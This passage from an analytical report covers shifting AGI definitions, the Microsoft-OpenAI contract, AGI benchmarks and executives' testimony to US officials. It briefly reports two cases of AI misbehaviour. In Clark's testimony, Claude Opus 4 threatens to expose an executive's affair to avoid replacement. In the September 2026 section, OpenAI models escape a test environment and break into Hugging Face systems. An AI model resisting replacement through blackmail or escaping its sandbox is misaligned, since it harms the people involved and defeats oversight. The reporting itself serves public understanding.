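Two months later the companies dropped the trigger. *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2026) summarises the amended agreement of 27 April 2026. Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products until 2032, but the licence becomes non-exclusive. Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, but added "as far as I can tell".

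The Information reported the total as $38 billion, which is 20 percent of $190 billion in revenue. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) forecasts that OpenAI will reach the limit around 2028. OpenAI can no longer stop paying early by reaching AGI, and Microsoft can no longer collect for decades if the panel never confirms it. Under the published terms, neither company now gains from an early or late declaration.

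OpenAI had a further reason to want fixed terms. It filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 (Fortune, 2026), and investors can value $38 billion by 2030 much more easily than payments that end when unnamed experts recognise AGI. The companies had been moving towards fixed sums and dates since 2023. They first tied AGI to a sum of profit, then set an end date for Microsoft's licence that AGI could not change, and finally set one for the payments.

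OpenAI used the term "AGI" more loosely after the clause was gone. In 2019 the company would not license AGI to Microsoft. In a statement published around the time of the June filing, Altman said he wanted to give "everyone on Earth a personal AGI".

At a briefing on 3 September, Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era". "I think it might be about this model," he said of GPT-6 Astra and the arrival of AGI, according to Axios. The April agreement allowed him to add that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore" and that AGI was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) counted the "AGI era" statement among the company's boldest claims to date. Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the company, pointed out that Brockman's statement came 129 days after the April agreement.

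The timing looks suspicious, but the simplest financial motive does not explain it. While the clause was in force, a successful declaration would have saved OpenAI billions, so a company motivated only by money should have made its boldest claim before April, but OpenAI held back. The clause may well have discouraged loose talk, because any executive who told reporters that AGI had arrived would have faced questions about whether the board was declaring it, and Microsoft's lawyers would have noticed. By September the remark carried no contractual risk. Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it has no direct consequences for the sender, and its credibility depends on what the sender wants. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* notes that OpenAI wanted a successful listing.

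Astra was also stronger than any model OpenAI had released before, and Brockman might have said the same about it with the clause still in force. One sequence of events is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. OpenAI never made a declaration under the contract, so nobody knows how a panel or a judge would have interpreted the definition. Much of what is public about the bargaining comes from leaks and from exhibits that Musk's lawyers chose to help his case. The record shows that two well-advised companies could renegotiate whenever the term AGI became inconvenient, but it contains very little about what either told governments in those years.

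## Tests and scores for AGI, and the claim that GPT-6 Astra meets it

If OpenAI had declared AGI while its contract with Microsoft still depended on it, the expert panel would have needed a way to check the claim. Researchers have proposed many tests that measure very different things. Some compare a system with skilled adults at ordinary tasks, while others give it a video game without telling it the rules. GPT-6 Astra nearly completed a set of these games in September 2026, as OpenAI's president was talking about an "AGI era", so it matters what the games do and don't measure.

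### Google DeepMind's levels

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares nine existing definitions and then proposes the Google DeepMind grading scheme. It concludes that a definition should concern what a system can do, regardless of how it works internally or whether anyone uses the ability. A ban on AI lawyers would therefore not stop a system that could practise law from counting as AGI.

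| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow example | General example in January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
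| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None (this would be superintelligence) |

The percentiles compare a program only with adults who already have the skill, which makes the standard much harder to meet than it looks. Suppose 20 adults in every 1,000 can translate from Polish. A program that translated better than five of those 20 would beat 985 of the 1,000 but still fall short of Competent, which requires beating ten of the 20.

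Morris and colleagues also placed other people's definitions on the scale. They put Suleyman's million-dollar test at Competent and OpenAI's Charter definition two levels higher, at Virtuoso. On that reading, OpenAI could not call a system AGI until it performed like the top 1 percent of skilled people across a wide range of tasks. Morris and colleagues doubted that the Charter was meant to cover physical work, since OpenAI had closed its robotics division in 2021.

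Morris and colleagues called their own placements of models approximate and said that a clear classification would need a standard set of tasks, which did not exist. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels, still finds that existing tests miss parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. The Google DeepMind grid also treats every system as either narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains, and their *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades generality in five steps.

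### Ten abilities and one total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems out of 100 points, with 100 meaning AGI. It defines AGI as AI with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of test results by working out which abilities tend to go together in people.

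| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each ability has its own components. In mathematics, for example, arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus carry two points each. GPT-4 earned four points, two for arithmetic and one each for algebra and probability, while GPT-5 earned all ten.

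With equal weights, the total score depends on how the theory divides abilities. Three of the ten abilities are kinds of memory, so memory makes up 30 percent of the total and reasoning only 10. If memory were a single ability, there would be eight abilities worth 12.5 points each, and the same GPT-5 model would score about 65 percent.

The choice of weights matters just as much. GPT-5 averaged 97 percent on general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 40 percent on the other seven abilities. Its total would be 68 percent if those first three abilities carried half the weight between them, and 46 percent if they carried a tenth. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, but accept that other weightings could be reasonable.

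*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a total also lets strength in one area hide a gap in another. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90 percent overall but zero for storing long-term memories, and so would forget everything it learned on the job. They compare the mind to an engine that is only as good as its weakest parts, which fits poorly with a score calculated by adding the parts up. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, seems far too harsh, because GPT-5's single zero would reduce its whole score to zero. Hendrycks and colleagues sensibly recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

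The list of abilities has the advantage that psychologists settled it before anyone was arguing about AI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that a developer therefore cannot pass by picking the abilities its model already has. But somebody still has to adapt the tests to machines, set the weights and certify the result, and those choices are open to dispute.

In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100 percent was unlikely within a year. The newest model in their table is GPT-5, which is about a year older than Astra. Their definition is a list of tasks rather than an automatic test, so anyone can grade a newer model, but two graders may well reach different totals.

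### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, places more weight on how quickly a system learns than on what it knows. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its latest test consists of small video games on a grid of coloured squares. The player gets a few controls and no explanation, and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, the designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go" so that training on internet text would be of little help.

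If the human baseline for a level is h moves and the AI takes a moves, the AI scores (h/a)². With a baseline of ten moves, an AI that takes 20 scores 25 percent and one that takes 100 scores 1 percent. The ratio h/a is capped at 1.15 so that one lucky shortcut won't distort the result. Later levels carry more weight. In a five-level game, the levels count for 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 of the score, in order. An AI that matched the human baseline on the first three levels and then got stuck would score 6/15, or 40 percent.

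Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. The foundation's report that humans can solve all of the games therefore does not mean that any one person can solve them all. The baseline for moves excludes people who failed to complete the level, so it is a tougher standard than the average person would set.

When the test came out in March 2026, the best model on the official leaderboard, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra got the lower score with the standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models and let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. It got the higher score with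 an adapter for OpenAI's own system. The adapter also preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 percent even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

The higher score, obtained with the adapter, looks like a reasonable measure of the product people actually use, because the adapter relies on general features that OpenAI built for managing long conversations and contains no strategy for these games. The standard harness discards the model's thoughts between moves, a disadvantage no human player faces. ARC Prize argues that a future AGI should manage with the standard harness anyway. It also has good reason to be wary of custom harnesses, because one took Opus 4.6 from zero to 97.1 percent on one game and left it at zero on another, which suggests that the skill lay in the harness.

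Mixing up the two scores produces misleading comparisons. The comparison that spread in September put Astra's 99.9 percent, achieved with OpenAI's harness, against 7.8 percent for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved with the standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out the mismatch and admitted that TNW had made the same comparison. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had already got 38.3 percent out of Sol in August by retaining its reasoning and condensing its history. The like-for-like improvements were still very large, from 7.8 to 62.7 percent with the standard harness and from about 38 to nearly 100 percent with OpenAI's.

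Astra also needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels when it ran with the adapter and at maximum reasoning effort. ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

By late November ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra got its perfect score with an adapter. If a score near 100 percent were enough for AGI, Google and Anthropic would have built it too. The test still distinguishes weaker models, since xAI's Grok 4.7 scored only 10 percent and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash about 6.

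### The claims of September 2026

Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize foundation, called Astra "the best model we've ever tested" in a quotation on OpenAI's launch page. But the foundation had warned when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated the warning for Astra: "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The test's games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, unlike most real work.

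OpenAI's president, Brockman, was less cautious, saying of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Nvidia's Jensen Huang soon announced that it had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) appeared on 10 September, a week after Astra's release. It points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that researchers have never agreed on a test.

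The society, which has its own research conference and journal, therefore checked Astra against the tests researchers had proposed. The oldest was Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. For that test, the society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. ARC-AGI-3 provided some of the best evidence about Astra itself. OpenAI's own figures were uneven. Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench.

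None of these figures measures a share of the economy's work. *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026) compares the company's claim with the definition in its Charter, and the comparison does not favor the company. Completing 72.6 percent of a set of computer tasks does not show that Astra outperforms people at most paid work, because the score does not measure how well people do the same tasks or how much of the economy the tasks represent.

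The society also included a test by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage. They proposed ten very different tasks and agreed that a system able to do at least eight would provide strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Marcus cited the test in his reply to Huang. In 2022 he had suggested a shorter list, which Morris and colleagues describe: understand a film, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write a 10,000-line program without bugs, and turn mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. They thought that failing some of these tasks might show that a system was not AGI, but that passing them all might not show that it was. Requiring eight tasks out of ten makes the test less dependent on any single task, but it also lets a system pass with two complete failures, the same weakness as in the Hendrycks total. Marcus also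 co-wrote the Hendrycks paper.

Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. An internal model stronger than Astra wrote the proposed proof. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI then used Astra to translate it into a formal language and check it. This is close to one of the tasks Marcus set in 2022, although he asked for a system that could do it with any proof.

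OpenAI could try to count both models towards AGI, because its Charter uses the plural "systems". Astra would have had to qualify alone under the 2019 contract with Microsoft, which used the singular.

### Already here, or not yet

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, the Google vice president who thinks AGI came years ago, first argued this in a 2023 essay with Peter Norvig. They pointed out that the best language models at the time could discuss almost any subject, work in several languages, handle images as well as text, and learn a new task from a few examples.

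Morris and colleagues replied that a model's generality isn't yet enough if it can write code or do mathematics but isn't reliably correct. This was a strong reply at the time, but it is weaker now that Astra gets nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems right. Anyone who rejected the claim in 2023 because the models were bad at mathematics now needs a different reason to reject it.

Ben Goertzel and Joscha Bach have other reasons. Goertzel, who uses Astra, told Musser that it does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it still lacks a creative spark. But most definitions of AGI require only that a machine match a person, so one that can do whatever Goertzel can do, and faster, would seem to qualify. His objection holds only if creativity is a separate requirement, and none of the scores above measures it directly.

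Bach objects to the amount of reading that models need, and he also thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would not need vast computing power for a simple question. ARC-AGI-3 tests part of his standard by measuring how much experience a player needs in a new game. Astra needs less than people do, but the test does not count what the model read beforehand. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its human players roughly $13 per game attempted. Bach still has a point about cost, although prices can fall quickly and his standard seems to describe something better than a human being.

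### What an official can take from a score

A score shows only that a particular model, connected to particular software, did certain tasks on a certain date, and officials need all of those details. Franzen notes that Nvidia reported 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in August 2026, but Nvidia had used the 25 public games. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps such results off its official leaderboard because developers can study the public games in advance. To demonstrate the problem, it released a program that gets 100 percent on them by replaying human moves. An official who heard about Nvidia's 100 percent in August and OpenAI's in November could easily have taken them for the same achievement.

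Keeping test puzzles private only partly solves the problem. The foundation did this for its two earlier benchmarks, but it still believes that developers trained models on huge numbers of similar puzzles, perhaps unintentionally. The puzzles use numbers to represent colours, and the foundation's best clue is that Google's Gemini 3 correctly identified the number for green without being told it.

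Low scores can mislead as well. In March 2026 the best models scored below 1 percent on the test, and *ARC-AGI-3* stated that machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were well out of reach. About six months later, Astra nearly finished the test. Sarma and colleagues found that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years. They recommend that governments fund independent testing that keeps producing new questions, and that they base their plans on observable events. Officials can prepare for one of their examples, an AI system completing a weeks-long software project on its own, without deciding whether the system is AGI.

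OpenAI made a judgement of this more useful sort when it launched Astra. It rated the model "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios reported that the company slowed the release to do more safety testing and limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Brockman's remark about AGI required no precautions, and because the contractual trigger no longer existed, it didn't change anyone's rights.

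## What executives told governments and what they asked for

OpenAI executives have been giving American officials dates for AGI since at least 2016. Sam Altman reminded a Senate committee in 2025 that his colleague Greg Brockman had testified in 2016 that AGI was probably 10 to 100 years away (*Testimony of Sam Altman*, 2025). Altman said OpenAI was now confident of reaching it while President Trump was in office. Trump's term ends in January 2029, toward the early end of Brockman's range.

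What Altman asked of the government had changed too. In 2023 he asked senators to consider licensing the most capable models, and in 2025 he told them the country needed more chips, energy and supercomputers.

### A reported briefing in 2017

In 2017, Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials in private that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and argued that the government should put billions of dollars into OpenAI. The account comes from a *New Yorker* article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, whose reporting is the subject of the podcast *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026).

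Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* that intelligence agencies found no evidence of the Chinese programme, and that one official called Altman's claim a "sales pitch". Somatirtha adds in *Sam Altman’s AI Race Claim Sparks US Funding Controversy* that Altman offered no concrete evidence when officials pressed him, and that one of them thought he was relying on hearsay.

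These recollections were published nine years later, and no transcript is public. If they are accurate, Altman made a claim about the present, which intelligence agencies could investigate. They can't check a forecast for 2027 or 2029 in the same way until that year comes. In April 2026 Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told the House committee on China that Chinese policymakers' goal is to put AI to use, not to build AGI (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, Chan 2026). He was describing China in 2026, so his testimony doesn't settle what was happening there in 2017.

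### The Senate hearings of 2023

In his prepared testimony to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) named AGI as OpenAI's mission but did not define it or give a date for it. He asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities", but did not say where the threshold should be. These requirements would have depended on what a model could do, so nobody would have had to decide whether it was AGI. He also wanted companies to test their models before release and publish the results.

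He also told senators that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", a reference to the limit on Microsoft's licence. His written statement did not mention that OpenAI and Microsoft had added a profit test to their contract four months earlier.

According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, read out Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman answered the question about jobs and called GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature". It was another witness, Gary Marcus, who gave a timeline for AGI ("maybe let's say it's 50 years") and pointed out that Altman had not told the senators his worst fear. Christina Montgomery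 of IBM asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, which is nearly the opposite of licensing its development.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic testified before the same subcommittee on 25 July. He gave no date for AGI either, but in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) he warned that in two to three years AI might be able to supply all the missing steps that keep most people from carrying out a large biological attack. Anthropic had spent six months studying this with biosecurity experts and found that the models of the time could fill in some of the steps, but incompletely and unreliably.

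Amodei explained to senators why he expected such rapid change. He estimated the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used in training, their speed and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. The number of chips was growing by a factor of two to five each year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Together, these rates give growth of roughly 5.7 to 20 times a year, or 32 to 400 times in two years. The calculation covers only the inputs to training, so it can't alone show that a system with 32 times the inputs will be able to help a terrorist. Amodei relied on Anthropic's biology study and a straightforward extrapolation from it for that step.

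Amodei asked the US government to secure the country's supply of chips and to keep chips, chipmaking equipment and trained models from people who would misuse them. He also asked it to require new models to pass safety tests before release, and to fund research into measuring AI, because the science of testing was still at an early stage. He accepted that strict tests might bring "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and thought this might be necessary. He presented these requests as a package, arguing that controls on the supply chain would give America enough "breathing room" to be strict with its own companies.

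Blumenthal repeated the warning at the hearing while calling for a new agency. According to The Washington Times (2023), he told the witnesses that a number of them had "put the timeline at two years" and that "it may be shorter". Amodei had given a range of two to three years in his written statement, so Blumenthal was citing the low end of that range.

Congress did not create the licences or the compulsory tests. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate working group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI and safeguards over three years, but little followed, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

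### Stargate

In a 25-minute phone call in January 2025, days before Trump's inauguration, Altman told Trump that the industry would achieve AGI during the coming administration. He also said that OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank had agreed a $100 billion deal to build data centres and reach AGI before Chinese competitors. The Japan Times (2025) attributes the AGI forecast to three people familiar with the call.

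Altman sounded more cautious in public that week. On 20 January he complained on X that "Twitter hype is out of control again" and denied that OpenAI was about to deploy AGI (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*). The two statements are compatible because one was about the near future and the other was about the next four years.

Trump announced the data centre project, Stargate, at a press conference on 21 January. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, stood beside Altman and said, "AGI is coming very, very soon". He added that superintelligence would follow and solve problems people had never thought they could solve. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) quotes his remarks, which include no definition of AGI and no year for its arrival. Altman put the project at $500 billion when he testified in May.

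Judging by The Japan Times' account, Altman's call to Trump was more an offer than a request. The companies would supply the money, and the new president would have a large investment to announce. OpenAI asked for public financial support two months later.

### The White House submissions of March 2025

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited comments on a national AI plan in February 2025, with a deadline of 15 March. Respondents included industry, academics, civil society groups and the media, according to Just Security. Axios (2025) reported that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark had also arranged to meet Trump officials and congressional Republicans that month to press for tighter controls on technology exports.

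In its submission of 6 March, Anthropic asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027. It expected that training a single leading model would by then take about five gigawatts, so the request would cover ten such projects. If powerful AI arrived in late 2026, most of this power would come too late to build the system but could still run copies of it.

Much of the submission concerned chips. Anthropic wanted the government to stop sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which were still legal. Countries in the middle tier of the export rules could order up to 1,700 advanced chips, worth about $40 million, without review. Anthropic wanted this limit lowered because it thought smugglers might take advantage of it. It also asked for more money for the agency that enforces the rules, and for agreements requiring countries at high risk of smuggling to cooperate.

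Amodei's earlier call for compulsory testing became more conditional. Anthropic now said developers "should be required" to test for critical national security risks if there was evidence of them, but that the government first needed to build its own ability to test models so it could gather that evidence. The company also urged the administration to find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and add AI to it. Anthropic sells AI to the government, so it stood to gain more directly from this than from most of its other requests.

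OpenAI replied a week later. In its submission, Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that America's AI sector "approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI)" while the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake it by 2030. He did not define AGI in this sentence or say when it would arrive. Lehane also wrote of the freedom to "access and benefit from AGI", but in its public summary OpenAI (2025) wrote of benefiting from "AI as it advances".

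OpenAI had the longer list of requests:

- **State laws:** protection from state rules on the security of advanced models, in return for a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Lehane counted 781 AI bills proposed in the states so far that year.
- **Copyright:** a government commitment to defend AI companies' freedom to train on copyrighted work under the doctrine of fair use. Without it, Lehane wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over".
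- **Money:** tax credits, loans, public investment and government promises to buy computing capacity.
- **Power and permits:** a national law to speed up power lines and pipelines, easier environmental approval, and priority for data centres when turbines and transformers were scarce.
- **Exports:** continued denial of advanced chips to China, but easier sales to friendly countries.
- **Government customers:** faster approval of AI tools for federal agencies, a process that Lehane said took 12 to 18 months.

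OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on export policy toward China but disagreed about much of the rest of the world. OpenAI wanted to move more countries into the top tier and abolish the limits on how much computing power those countries could buy, while Anthropic wanted to tighten controls on the middle tier. OpenAI described the world outside China as the "Total Addressable Market", a term from sales planning.

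The companies also used DeepSeek's R1 model, which had attracted worldwide attention in January, to argue for different policies. OpenAI said R1 was a sign that America's lead was narrowing, and argued for fair use and against state laws. Anthropic reported that R1 had answered most of its questions about biological weapons, even when they were asked with an obviously malicious purpose, and argued that the government needed to be able to test models quickly.

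Google and OpenAI both asked for lighter regulation and looser copyright rules in their submissions, according to Silicon Republic's *US AI Action Plan* (2025).

The administration published its plan later that year. Anthropic responded that many of the recommendations reflected its own, including those on faster permits, federal use of AI and safety testing. It said it still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards. In October, OpenAI (2025) also welcomed the plan and asked the same White House office for further help with energy.

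### Altman and Clark before Congress

Altman testified to the Senate again on 8 May 2025, at a Commerce Committee hearing on winning the AI race. He called AGI "a weakly defined term", then defined it as a system that can "tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". The definition he attached to his date for AGI is easier to meet than the one in OpenAI's Charter, because a system could satisfy it without being autonomous or outperforming people.

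Altman told senators that progress would need so much equipment because a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Under this rule, each equal step in intelligence multiplies the resources needed by the same factor. If that factor is ten, a company that has spent $10 billion needs $100 billion for the next step and $1 trillion for the one after that. Such spending makes sense only if the benefits grow faster than the costs. Altman said OpenAI believed they did, but he gave no figures.

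Two years earlier, Amodei had also told senators that AI improves as developers use more computing power, and had concluded that the government should test it. Altman concluded, "Infrastructure is destiny, and we need a lot more of it." He did not repeat the request for licences in his written testimony. Fortune (2025) attributed the contrast partly to the hearing's subject, competition with China.

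Clark testified on 25 June before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (*Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). He said that powerful AI "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027" (*Testimony of Jack Clark*, 2025), which is a date for the capability, not its economic effects. His definition was shorter than the one in Anthropic's submission. He called powerful AI a major advance on existing systems and compared it to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", but didn't list the abilities it would need.

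Clark asked for stronger chip controls, more federal testing, faster government use of AI and, again, 50 gigawatts of power. His evidence was more detailed than Altman's. He said Anthropic had found that DeepSeek's R1 models, at release, were about six months behind the best American ones. He also described a test in which Claude Opus 4 acted as an assistant at a fictional company and was given information that an executive who planned to replace it was having an affair. In some runs the model threatened to reveal the affair. Clark stressed that the experiment was extreme and said models from the other major laboratories behaved similarly.

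Committee members responded to this part of his testimony. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of AI breaking loose from human control, and the Republican Neal Dunn asked about the blackmail test. Peter Wildeford, quoted at length in thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, described several such exchanges. They show that members took the subject seriously, but Dunn's question was about an experiment that had already happened, so it would have made sense no matter when powerful AI was expected.

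Anthropic gave much the same date throughout 2025, but with different degrees of confidence. Its March submission said that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The introduction to the same document was worded more confidently but gave a less precise date, saying that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration". On its website Anthropic wrote, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Someone who saw a 10 percent chance of powerful AI by early 2027 could honestly say that it "could emerge" by then, but not that they expected it to. Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* quoted the "we expect" sentence.

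In comments on a draft report for California's governor, Anthropic wrote that powerful AI might arrive "as early as the end of 2026" and asked for rules requiring developers to be open about their safety and security practices. An outside witness, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, quoted forecasts by Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to a House subcommittee, and argued that the government should both protect the companies' trade secrets and monitor what they were building.

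### The calls for regulation in 2026

OpenAI's requests to Congress in the first half of 2026 emphasised China and national security. In a February memo to lawmakers, it accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models through distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another (Seetharaman and Arámburo, 2026). In May, Lehane (2026) wrote to the leaders of both parties in the House and Senate about the importance of "strategic compute", and called the most advanced AI systems "strategic assets" for scientific discovery and cyber defence.

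On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked Washington to create international tools for slowing AI development if it began to move beyond human control. Altman told reporters at the Capitol the next day that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the petition. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described him as trying to take both sides of the argument. Also on 28 July, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued for giving everyone access to "personal superintelligence" to guard against control by a few companies and governments.

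The alarm grew in September. OpenAI had disclosed that some of its models broke out of a test environment, connected to the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Four days later, and nine days after Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era", Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk said within hours that they agreed, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026).

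Amodei addressed this appeal to companies. ABC News, however, counted all three men among technology leaders seeking greater government oversight. The difference matters because a company can slow down on its own, but only a government can make the company's competitors slow down too. Neither outlet reported a new AGI date from any of them. The worries they described were about self-improving systems and models that had already escaped from a test.

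On 14 September, President Trump called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said that holding an emergency session to regulate AI would mean losing the race to China, and proposed that Congress meet the heads of the companies instead. Other Republicans disagreed. Representative Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the escaped models.

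Democrats pressed for action but disagreed on what to do. Chuck Schumer, their Senate leader, demanded a classified briefing. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, wanted to ban superintelligent AI and pause work on advanced systems, while others favoured safety reviews and compulsory reporting. House members had already proposed a bipartisan bill requiring developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. But the House had only four working days left before the midterm campaign, and no bill was close to passing in that time, according to eNCA. The government's only new check was a voluntary security review with unclear terms, which it had introduced in August.

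"We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Senator Mark Warner told the Associated Press, whose report ABC News carried.

| When and to whom | Claim | Definition | Request | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, US intelligence officials (reported) | Altman: China has an "AGI Manhattan Project" | None reported | Billions of dollars for OpenAI | Agencies found no evidence of the project |
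| May 2023, Senate | Altman: AGI is OpenAI's mission, no date | None | Licences or registration, testing, disclosure | No licensing law |
| July 2023, Senate | Amodei: grave misuse risks in two to three years, no AGI date | A specific danger, mainly biological | Secure chip supply, compulsory tests, research funding | No compulsory tests |
| January 2025, Trump (reported call) | Altman: AGI during Trump's term | None reported | No specific request reported | Trump announced Stargate |
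| 21 January 2025, Stargate announcement | Son: AGI "very, very soon" | None | None in the remarks quoted | The companies went ahead with Stargate |
| 6 March 2025, White House | Anthropic: powerful AI as soon as late 2026 or 2027 | Four properties | Power, chip controls, government testing and purchases | Plan matched many requests |
| 13 March 2025, White House | OpenAI: America "approaches" AGI, no date | None | Finance, power, fair use, relief from state laws | OpenAI welcomed the plan |
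| May 2025, Senate | Altman: AGI during Trump's term | Human level "in many fields" | Infrastructure | OpenAI asked for more help with energy in October |
| June 2025, House | Clark: powerful AI "buildable" by late 2026 or early 2027 | "A country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Chip controls, testing, purchases, power | Members asked about loss of control |
| September 2026, public statements | Amodei, Altman and Musk: AI is moving too fast, no new AGI date reported | None reported | A slower pace, more oversight | Trump refused, Congress divided |

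### Support, restrictions on rivals and rules for the industry

Most of these requests fall into three groups. Companies asked for support, such as money, energy, data and copyright exemptions. They asked the government to restrict foreign rivals, mainly by keeping advanced chips out of China. And they asked for rules on the AI industry, including licences, tests and disclosure, or for relief from such rules.

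| Request | OpenAI, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
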